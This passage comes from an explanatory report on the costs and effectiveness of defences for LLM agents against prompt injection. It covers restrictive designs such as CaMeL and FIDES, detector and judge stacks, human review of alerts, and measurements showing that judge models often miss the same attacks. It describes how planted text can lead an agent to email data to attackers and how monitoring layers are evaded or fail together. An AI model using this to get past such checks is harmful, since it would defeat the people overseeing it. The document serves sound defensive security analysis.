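Identifying the bottleneck isn't enough to decide where to spend, because when every step is necessary, halving the success rate of any one of them halves the loss. In the two-step example, the company saves $210,000 by halving either the agent's obedience rate or the judge's miss rate, so it should choose whichever is cheaper to halve. The bottleneck matters more when an improvement is a fixed number of percentage points. Taking five points off the judge's 10.5 percent removes nearly half of the loss, while taking five points off the agent's 20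 percent removes a quarter.

A network can also include the chance that a purchase fails. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane, 2026) studies small businesses adopting zero trust, an architecture that checks every request for access. One of its networks estimates whether a business will manage to adopt zero trust, given its budget and old equipment, and another estimates how well the architecture then works. If the second judge in the running example had only a 70 percent chance of working as an independent layer, and a 30 percent chance of doing nothing, its expected saving would fall from $376,000 to $263,000, barely more than its price.

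Sometimes the best thing a company can buy is information, which is worth however much better the company expects to do by having it before deciding. Suppose the expected loss is $420,000 and the company thinks the second judge is equally likely to be independent of the first, for a net gain of $126,000, or to miss half of what the first one misses, for a net loss of $40,000. Buying the judge now gives an average gain of $43,000. If the company could find out first which case is true, it would buy the judge only in the good case, for an average gain of $63,000. Testing both judges on the same attacks is therefore worth up to the difference, $20,000.

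The company can use the same method to compare studies. If a success is equally likely to cost $10,000 or $30,000, learning the correct figure is worth about $52,000, which is more than the test of the judges is worth. But if the company knows that the cost is between $18,000 and $22,000, a more exact figure is worth nothing, because the company would buy the judge at any cost in that range. The most valuable measurement is the one most likely to prevent an expensive mistake, and the most uncertain input may not be the best one to measure.

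### False precision

Supporters partly share critics' worry that a calculation full of guesses looks more reliable than it is. Jack Jones, who designed FAIR, told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy instead, according to the trade press article *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*. A range of $67,000 to $2.6 million is accurate if it contains the true figure, even though it is imprecise.

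Ranges don't help if the model leaves out something important. A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that it would be better to ask experts directly for the total damage, because they would account for effects the model omits, such as a possible rise in attacks once they become profitable or in defensive spending as losses grow. The commenter added that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about the model's structure, which the organisers chose.

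SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that those who estimate only a total may be imagining different scenarios. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. But it accepted that the fixed nature of its models is probably their biggest drawback, and said it would like to try both approaches.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used both a step-by-step model and direct estimates. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful exploits needed for a destructive worm. In their model, expected damage from the first major attack rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Direct estimates suggested the risk would rise three- to fivefold. Halstead and Righetti broadly agreed with the median respondents on the order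 of magnitude, but there was much less agreement on how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. A single estimate of the total would have hidden those disagreements.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the total is right, because the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each wave and all of them had read an earlier version of the report. Some of their other forecasts soon looked outdated. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster with a strong track record expected 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative.

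The history of nuclear safety supports a modest case for numerical estimates. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the chance of a reactor accident. Critics attacked its figures, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But as SaferAI's post recounts, the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from such events.

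## The case for restricting permissions, and what each kind of defence costs

Scenario models need a number for every step between an attack and a loss, and many of those numbers are guesses. A builder can sometimes remove a step instead of estimating it. If the agent in the running example has no way to email anyone outside the company, planted text can't make it email a file to an attacker, however persuasive the text is. The judge's miss rate and the number of attempts then no longer matter for that attack.

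### Designs that rule out the harmful action

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their detectors depend on current language models. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

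| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Misuse a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
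| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside data only by reference | Change the value behind the reference |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the outside data | Change the values the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

A builder can also withhold data or authority. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The example agent has all three, and an attacker needs all three to steal data by email. The company could let the agent read only mail from trusted senders, deny it access to confidential files, or let it send mail only to approved addresses.

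### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM design with a program and a set of rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in recent messages and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the meeting time to that address.
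2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the messages to another model that has no tools. The interpreter stores this model's answer as a variable, so the planning model never reads it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it.

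If an attacker has planted a message with a false address for Bob, the extracting model may well return that address. But the program still sends only one message, and a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source will block it. The rule also blocks the program's message when the extracted address really is Bob's.

The guarantee is that text in the messages can't add a tool call to the program, and can't put a value into a call if the rules forbid values from that source. It holds for any wording and any number of attempts, provided the user's request is honest, the labels and rules are correct, and the interpreter and tools work as intended.

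Microsoft's FIDES applies similar labels in an agent that can choose its steps as it goes. It treats anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Costa and colleagues prove that, for any given sequence of actions, confidential data has no effect on what the agent writes to places an attacker can see. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could infer from the choice of actions or their timing.

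Several other dangers stay outside these guarantees:

- An attacker can still change the text of a permitted email, for example by making a summary misleading.
- Malicious instructions in the user's own prompt or in a tool's description count as trusted.
- The model can misunderstand an honest request.
- Labels no longer follow a value once it enters a model's conversation, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out. FIDES handles this by marking the whole conversation as untrusted.

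Later designs extend the approach. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and outside data to each other through separate channels. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes a complete plan with branches before it sees the screen, and the agent keeps up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the plan, but can trick the model that reads the screen into following a branch the attacker prefers.

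### Tasks completed with and without restrictions

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The completion rates in the table are for runs without attacks. The overall rates weight each group of tasks by its size, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| | No restrictions | Untrusted data hidden | Data hidden and rules enforced |
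|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 65% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 64% | 48% |
| All tasks | 82% | 61% | 52% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 21 | 0 |

About two thirds of the lost tasks failed before any rule blocked anything, mostly because GPT-4o handled hidden values badly. A better model recovers some of them. With OpenAI's o1, the restricted agent completed 68 percent of travel tasks instead of 41 percent. CaMeL itself completed 49 of the 97 tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, though they didn't test that model without restrictions.

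Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons ignore human approval. Many unrestricted agents ask a person before every consequential action, whereas a restricted agent asks only when an action would break a rule. With the o3-mini model, an unrestricted agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. When nobody was available to approve anything, the unrestricted agent completed 24 percent of tasks, FIDES 50 percent, and Prudentia, a version whose planner knows the rules, 59 percent.

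Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is riskier than approving each job separately, because a user who endorses a poisoned email allows all ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop malicious actions, but the testers in Anthropic's approval study stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

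### The reply from those who use detectors

Many useful tasks depend on instructions the agent finds along the way, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. A plan written in advance can't include them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 such tasks and tests ten defences on them. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o. PromptGuard2 and PIGuard are detectors that look for planted instructions, and DRIFT is a restrictive design that can revise its plan.

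| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL is perfectly secure here but useless. PIGuard does little better because it can't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. These results are evidence against any defence that treats all outside instructions as untrustworthy, whether it relies on detection or restriction.

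Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends heavily on how often attacks happen. If one task in 100 contains an attack, CaMeL loses about 140 completed tasks for each successful attack it prevents, and DRIFT loses about 63. Restrictions prevent some useful work even when nobody is attacking, so they are easiest to justify where a single successful attack would cause very large losses.

Rules can also be wrong. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, put a gateway that enforced two simple rules in front of an agent's tools. The agent could send messages and payments only to destinations that the user had named or that were in the company directory, and it could take risky actions such as deletion only if the user's request contained a matching word. When they replayed AgentDojo's recorded actions, the gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks and left 91 of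 97 legitimate tasks untouched. It missed attacks that sent a phishing link to a real colleague. Five of the six tasks it wrongly blocked involved inviting a new user whose address was on a web page. Adding such addresses to the directory automatically would fix this, but attackers would then try to get their own addresses added.

Rules can also miss a bad sequence of individually acceptable actions. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent, including one that isolated a computer from the network without the required approval. Simplified CaMeL rules, which checked only where data came from, caught one. CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before it runs, caught all seven, although its designers had chosen plans that CaMeL's rules can't easily express. CaMeLoT can also reject safe programs, because it checks paths through loops that the program would never take.

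A restriction therefore has a miss rate too, but its failures are likely to come all at once. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a mistake in the rules lets every attack through. With 200 attempts a year at $20,000 each, the expected annual loss is $80,000, but it comes as a $4 million loss about once in 50 years. If a judge that misses 10.5 percent of attacks still checks each action, the $4 million loss falls to $420,000 and the expected annual loss to $8,400. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to combine fixed limits with detectors, as long as the mistake doesn't also disable the judge.

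### Putting every cost in one sum

A builder comparing a restriction with a detector needs the total yearly cost of each design, which is the expected loss plus the costs listed in the table. The last column breaks down the $250,000 price of the second judge in the running example. Its figures are invented and are based on 100,000 legitimate actions a year.

| Cost | Calculation | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
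| Purchase and upkeep | Yearly price | $30,000 |
| Computing | Actions × cost per check | 100,000 × $0.05 = $5,000 |
| Delay | Actions × waiting time × value of time | 100,000 × 3 seconds at $60 an hour = $5,000 |
| False alarms | Legitimate actions × false alarm rate × cost of each | 100,000 × 4.2% × $50 = $210,000 |
| Human review | Actions reviewed × cost per review | None |
| Lost tasks | Tasks the design rules out × value of each | None |

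False alarms account for 84 percent of the second judge's price. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, which Anthropic reports for its own judge, the price would fall to $60,000. The second judge saves $210,000 by catching half of the attacks that the first one misses, so it would bring a net gain of $150,000 instead of a net loss of $40,000. Cutting false alarms could therefore be worth more to this company than cutting misses, provided that the second judge still catches as many attacks.

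Some designs need more computing and time than others. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the extra model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds. Storing common plans and using ordinary software for simple extraction can cut the time and computing by up to half. Fixed rules need much less of both. The checks in Ali and colleagues' prototype took less than a fifth of a millisecond per action in nearly all cases, not counting network delays.

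The main cost of a restriction is usually the tasks the agent can no longer do. Suppose outgoing email accounts for 80 percent of the example's expected loss, or $336,000, and the agent answers 20,000 customers a year. Banning outside email is worthwhile only if the extra cost of having staff answer instead is below $16.80 per customer. At $25, the ban costs $500,000 and saves $336,000.

A narrower rule can do much better. If a destination rule stopped 89 percent of the attacks that get past the judge and blocked 6 percent of replies, as in Ali and colleagues' replay, it would save about $299,000 and cost about $31,000 in lost replies. Real customers often write from unknown addresses, so the rule would probably block more than 6 percent. Excluding the cost of building it, the rule would still save more than it cost until it blocked about 60 percent of replies.

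### False alarms in a stack

The false alarm formula for two layers extends to any number. A legitimate request gets past layer i with probability 1 − fᵢ, so if any of n independent layers can block it, the stack's false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

If five layers each flag 2 percent of requests independently, together they flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If they always flagged the same requests, the combined rate would be 2 percent, and if they never did, it would be 10 percent. Assuming independence can therefore greatly overstate the combined rate but can understate it only slightly.

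The false alarm rate per action understates the disruption to an agent's work, because each task takes several actions. Tasks in AgentDyn average about seven steps. If each step independently has a 9.6 percent chance of a false alarm, 51 percent of seven-step tasks are interrupted at least once. To keep the combined rate for all five layers at 2 percent per action, each layer can wrongly block only 0.4 percent of actions. Anthropic's judge already achieves this. OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1 percent of the actions it checked, though some of those denials may have been correct.

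The company could also require two layers to agree before blocking. With five independent layers that each have a 2 percent false alarm rate, this would reduce the overall false alarm rate from 9.6 to 0.4 percent. If each layer misses 10.5 percent of attacks, the joint miss rate would rise from about 0.001 to 0.06 percent. That is usually a good trade-off, but the joint miss rate would be much higher if the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

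Builders also have to allow for how rare attacks are. Ali and colleagues used synthetic requests to test a defence layer that combines fixed rules with a risk score. A stricter threshold stopped 92 more of 1,093 attacks but blocked 77 more of 555 legitimate requests. They conclude that the stricter setting is better if a successful attack costs more than about 0.84 times as much as a wrongly denied action. That figure holds only when attacks outnumber legitimate requests about two to one, as in their test set. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the stricter setting blocks about 1,650 more legitimate requests for each extra attack it stops. If each wrongly blocked request costs $50 and a successful attack costs $20,000, the stricter setting costs over $80,000 for each $20,000 loss it prevents.

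### How many alerts people should review

Human reviewers can release legitimate actions that the stack has blocked, but they may also release attacks. In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, reviewers see a share s of the alerts, chosen at random, and the system blocks the rest automatically. The reviewers correctly uphold 90 percent of alerts about real attacks and wrongly uphold 5 percent of false alarms. This gives

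share of attacks stopped = 98.4% × (1 − 0.10s)

false alarm rate = 14.3% × (1 − 0.95s).

Reviewing every alert cuts the false alarm rate from 14.3 to 0.7 percent, but it also lowers the share of attacks stopped from 98.4 to 88.5 percent, because reviewers make mistakes. Limited capacity only restricts how many alerts they can see.

The paper's formulas imply that the company should review either as many alerts as it can or none, although the paper concludes that the best share lies somewhere in between. Both formulas are linear, so each additional alert reviewed brings the same average gain and the same average loss. In the paper's example, where attacks make up 2 percent of events, reviewing every alert removes about 1,330 false alarms per 10,000 events but releases about 20 attacks. Ignoring reviewers' pay, that is worthwhile if a missed attack costs less than about 68 false alarms. In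 the running example, a missed attack costs as much as 400 false alarms, so the company should review none.

Partial review makes sense when some alerts are more doubtful than others. Let q be the chance that a particular alert is a real attack, and suppose a review costs $5. The review is worthwhile if

0.95 × $50 × (1 − q) > 0.10 × $20,000 × q + $5,

which means that q must be below about 2 percent. The company should send its most doubtful alerts to people and let the system block the rest. The paper mentions ordering alerts by score as a possible extension.

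All of the paper's results come from formulas and simulations with invented detectors and reviewers, so it provides no evidence that real reviewers uphold 90 percent of alerts about attacks. If real reviewers recognised only 13.6 percent of attacks, like the testers in Anthropic's study, full review would reduce the share of attacks stopped to about 13 percent. Reviewers who know that the system has flagged an action would probably do better.

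### When another layer makes a system worse

An input filter adds cost but no protection against an attack that never passes through it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states a general version as a theorem: a control on one component of an agent, such as its tools, can't detect an attack confined to another, such as its memory.

Adding a layer can also increase risk. OscarD (2025) points out in the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that spreading resources thinly can leave every layer too weak to stop a capable attacker. Suppose a budget buys either one judge that misses 2 percent of attacks or two that each miss 15 percent. The single judge is better unless the second judge in the pair catches at least 87 percent of the attacks the first misses. If the two judges' errors were independent, the second would catch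 only 85 percent of those attacks.

OscarD also warns that more components give attackers more to exploit. Suppose the existing stack misses a share m of attacks, the new layer misses a share c of those, and a flaw in the new layer lets through an extra share a of all attacks. The new layer makes the system less secure when

a > m(1 − c).

If the stack misses 10.5 percent of attacks and the new layer catches half of those, a flaw it introduces outweighs the benefit only if it lets through more than 5.25 percent of attacks. If the stack misses 0.1 percent, that threshold falls to 0.05 percent. A builder with a strong stack should therefore be especially careful about adding a layer that needs broad permissions or complicated code.

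Adding a layer of defence can also make human reviewers less reliable. Suppose the existing layers flag 90 percent of attacks and reviewers confirm 90 percent of those alerts, so the system stops 81 percent of attacks. A new detector raises the share flagged to 95 percent, but the extra alerts tire the reviewers, who now confirm only 80 percent of the flagged attacks. The system then stops only 76 percent of attacks.

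Finally, an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working can plant an obvious attack to trigger the detector. If PromptGuard2 finds a planted instruction, it discards everything the tool returned, including information the agent needs. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, it prevented about 11 successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks, but the agent completed 35 fewer of the users' own tasks.

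## Do the layers fail independently?

The value of a second judge to the company in the running example depends on how often it misses attacks that got past the first. Lohn's blockade model, like most other calculations with layers, assumes that layers fail independently. Two studies tested this assumption in 2026, and in both, some stacks let through at least about four times as many attacks as the product rule predicts.

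### What correlation does to the joint miss rate

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is exactly

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here r is the correlation between the layers' misses, with each layer's result coded as 1 for an attack it misses and 0 for one it stops. If r is zero, the identity reduces to the product rule. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a system of safeguards for high-risk AI models, uses this identity to show how positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second detector.

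Small correlations are expensive. For two judges that each miss 10.5 percent of attacks, the square root is 0.094, so every 0.1 of correlation adds almost one percentage point to the joint miss rate and about $38,000 to the company's expected yearly loss. The second judge costs $250,000, so it saves more than it costs only if r is below about a third.

The same r can mean different things for different pairs of layers, because r can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 10.5 percent of attacks and the other misses 52.9 percent, r can't exceed 0.32. At that value, the weaker layer misses every attack the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

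Testing each layer separately can assure a builder only that the full stack misses no more attacks than its best layer does alone.

### Why unrelated judges miss the same attacks

Two judges can have correlated misses even if they share no training data, code or design. Suppose 21 percent of attacks are hard, and each judge has an independent 50 percent chance of missing each hard attack but stops all the others. Each judge then misses 10.5 percent of attacks, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5.25 percent of all attacks. This is nearly five times the 1.1 percent that the product rule gives, even though the judges fail independently on any particular attack.

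Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software in 1985, as Yang notes. Let θ(x) be the chance that an independently written program fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

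Littlewood and Miller later extended the argument to programs developed by different methods. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is the theoretical case for pairing a judge with a different kind of layer, such as fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in a command.

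The best-known experiment on the question tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 versions written independently from one specification. Each version went through a million tests, according to the engineering writer Jack Ganssle. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

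Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Their result shows that nobody should calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, though extra versions may still help.

### Common causes and the limit they set

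Some attacks exploit a weakness that every layer shares. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an attack written in transliterated Telugu. If the input filter can't parse it, the output filter can't either, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to miss rates for a system deployed in India.

Reliability engineers usually describe such failures with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events which disable the whole group. If two layers each have miss rate p, the joint miss rate is roughly

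βp + ((1 − β)p)².

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical β values of 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment. With a β of 5 percent, two judges that each miss 10.5 percent of attacks would jointly miss about 1.5 percent. The same paper compares several failure models that agree on every pair of components but differ in how often three or more fail together. Testing layers in pairs is therefore not enough to predict how a larger stack will behave.

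Eslamimehr derives a limit for stacks of any size. Suppose a common-cause event happens with probability at most γ, and the layers fail independently whenever it doesn't happen, with miss rates of at most ε₁ to εₙ. The joint miss rate is then at most

γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂…εₙ.

As the number of layers grows, the product shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same. If γ is 1 percent, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 2.1 percent for two of the example's judges, 1.1 percent for three and 1.0 percent for ten. In the running example, a 1 percent miss rate means a loss of $40,000 a year. The true loss may be lower, since some layers may keep working during the common-cause event, but the company can't certify a lower figure from these assumptions. To promise a joint miss rate below 0.1 percent, it would have to show that γ is below 0.1 percent.

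Independence is hard to show by testing. If 560 test attacks produce no joint miss, the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. Six independent judges would all miss the same attack about once in 750,000 attacks, and to confirm that rate the company would need more than two million test attacks without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli made the same objection about aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that at very high reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak.

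### Assumed corrections

Engineers therefore often assume a value for the dependence. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally have plenty of data on how often a component fails, but very little on how often several fail together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital controls in nuclear power plants, obtains β from a score sheet. An assessor grades the system from A to E on eight factors and divides the total score by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.1 percent for straight E's to 30 percent for straight A's, the worst result. The sheet makes assessments consistent, but β still depends on the assessor's judgment.

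Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, uses an assumed correction for AI safeguards. CivicShield is a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots. For one type of attack, Patil estimates that four of the layers let through 30, 15, 20 and 5 percent of attempts, which multiply to 0.045 percent. To allow for dependence, Patil blends this product with the weakest layer's rate:

(product of the rates)^(1 − ρ) × (weakest layer's rate)^ρ,

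where ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. The paper's table of results rises from 0.8 percent at ρ = 0.3 to 8.2 percent at ρ = 0.7.

These figures are unreliable. The formula actually gives 0.3 percent and 4.3 percent for those two values of ρ. The published 8.2 percent is also impossible, because the human reviewers in the stack miss only 5 percent on their own and the joint miss rate can't be higher than that. Even when applied correctly, the formula breaks this limit as ρ nears 1, because it approaches the weakest layer's miss rate instead of the strongest layer's. Patil acknowledges that ρ is an estimate and calls measuring it essential.

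### Yang's measurements

Yang's October 2026 study measured the dependence between layers directly. It covers 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve only a warning. One layer is a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four layers are judge models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer evaluated every action, so Yang could count the attacks that got past any combination of them.

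The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 harmful actions. The product rule predicts that both would miss 1.1 percent, but both missed 5.2 percent, or 29 actions. The rules missed 13.4 percent. The predicted share missed by both the rules and Opus was 1.4 percent, and the actual share was 1.3 percent, or seven actions.

Each judge had 59 misses, and 29 of them, about half, were shared. This matches the running example's less favourable case, in which the second judge misses half of what the first misses. The correlation is 0.43, and β is about 46 percent, which is far outside the usual range for equipment and above the worst score on the nuclear checklist. Patil's formula would need a ρ of 0.68 for the two judges and about zero for the rules and Opus, so no single correction could have been right for both pairs.

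To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through the same share of attacks. For Haiku and Opus it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. If two layers overlap completely, n is 1 when their miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. Yang reports this minimum beside each result, because a pair with very unequal miss rates can have a high n without being independent.

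Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang added a DeepSeek judge and tested it on two of the three sets of actions. Each pairing of this judge with another was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as two Claude judges. Eslamimehr recommends using different vendors to reduce common causes of failure, but these results suggest that using a different kind of mechanism matters more.

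A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting escalations to a person as misses. But combining the extended rules with any three of the judges caught the same attacks as using the original rules with them, because the judges already caught everything new that the pack could find. For each trio of judges, a crude list of 50 patterns caught two or three attacks that the trio had missed, even though the list missed 86 percent of attacks on its own.

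### Escalations and changing models

Some of the results depend on how Yang scores an action that a layer sends to a person. The GPT-5.5 judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. If the person always stops them, the judge's miss rate is 1.4 percent, the lowest of the four. If nobody reviews them, the rate is 9.8 percent. With that judge alone, the running example's expected loss would be $57,000 in the first case and $393,000 in the second. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6 percent of these actions, like the testers in Anthropic's approval study, the loss would be about $347,000.

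The table gives the number of harmful actions that each stack missed under both ways of scoring.

| Stack | Misses if escalations count as stopped | Equivalent layers | Misses if escalations count as missed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
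| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Four judges do slightly better than the rules with Opus if a reliable reviewer handles the escalations, and much worse without a reviewer. Yang found five conclusions that changed this way, always in favour of the judge that escalated most. A company should therefore count an escalation as a stop only if it has tested its reviewers.

Yang also found that requesting a model by name doesn't guarantee that it will be the one to answer. The study requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a log field naming the model that responded. The substitutions affected 79 percent of the harmful actions in one set and 32 percent in another, so their effect could easily have been mistaken for a difference between the sets.

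Versions of the same judge can differ a lot. The Sonnet 5 judge missed 95 harmful actions and flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In Yang's repeat of the test, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions and flagged 76 harmless ones. At the running example's costs, Sonnet 4.6 would save about $530,000 a year in attack losses but add about $950,000 a year in false-alarm costs. Part of the difference came from how Yang ran the test, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and 6 false alarms.

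The dependence between layers was much steadier. In the repeated test, with every version fixed, two judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.2, counting escalations as misses. A company that changes its judge should measure the miss rate again, but it can be fairly confident that the misses of two general-purpose judges will still overlap.

### The rules on outside data

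The rules had an advantage in Yang's test because they came from the same project as the test actions. The project's developers tuned the rules on one set of actions and patched them after seeing another. On those two sets, the rules missed about 6 percent of the harmful actions. On the third set, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9 percent.

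A layer can be independent and still not catch much. On the third set alone, stacks that included the rules did significantly better than pairs of judges in at most 1 of 12 comparisons. Yang also tested 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team, and the rules missed 77 percent of them. On these snippets, pairs of the rules and a judge fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

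Yang doesn't claim to have proved independence, even on the combined data. Yang set a limit in advance on how much dependence to tolerate, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge was clearly within it. For the rules and Opus, the odds that the rules miss an attack could be anywhere from 0.37 to 1.79 times as high when Opus misses it as when Opus stops it. That range excludes the strong overlap found between judges, but not a moderate one.

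### Second judge or rule layer

Suppose the company has one judge and is choosing between adding a second judge and adding the rules. The table applies Yang's results to the company's 200 attempts a year, at $20,000 per success.

| Stack | Remaining loss if independent | Remaining loss as measured | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | $44,000 | $207,000 | $140,000 to $294,000 |
| Judge and rules | $56,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 to $103,000 |

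A company that relied on separate tests would buy the second judge because it has the lower miss rate, but on the joint measurements, the rules are better by about $157,000 a year. The two ranges don't overlap, so the small number of joint misses is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence is weaker for some other combinations. When Yang compared every pair containing the rules with every pair of judges, the ranges overlapped in 10 of 24 cases, or in 2 of 24 if escalations count as misses.

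The company also has to subtract what each layer costs. The second judge saves $213,000 but costs $250,000, a net loss of $37,000. The rules save $370,000, but they flagged 17 of the 246 harmless actions (6.9 percent) in two of Yang's sets. At that rate, with 100,000 legitimate actions a year and $50 per false alarm, false alarms would cost about $345,000, leaving $25,000 to pay for the rules themselves. If the rules flagged 2 percent of the company's legitimate actions, $270,000 would be left. The rules are the better purchase in both cases, but only a test on the company's own legitimate traffic can show whether they are worth buying.

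The choice also depends on whether the rules cover what the company's agent does. If the rules missed 52.9 percent of attacks independently of the judge, the remaining loss would be $222,000, slightly more than with a second judge. The company should therefore collect the attacks that its current judge misses and test both the rules and the second judge on them. The rules have no security advantage over the second judge unless they stop at least half of those attacks.

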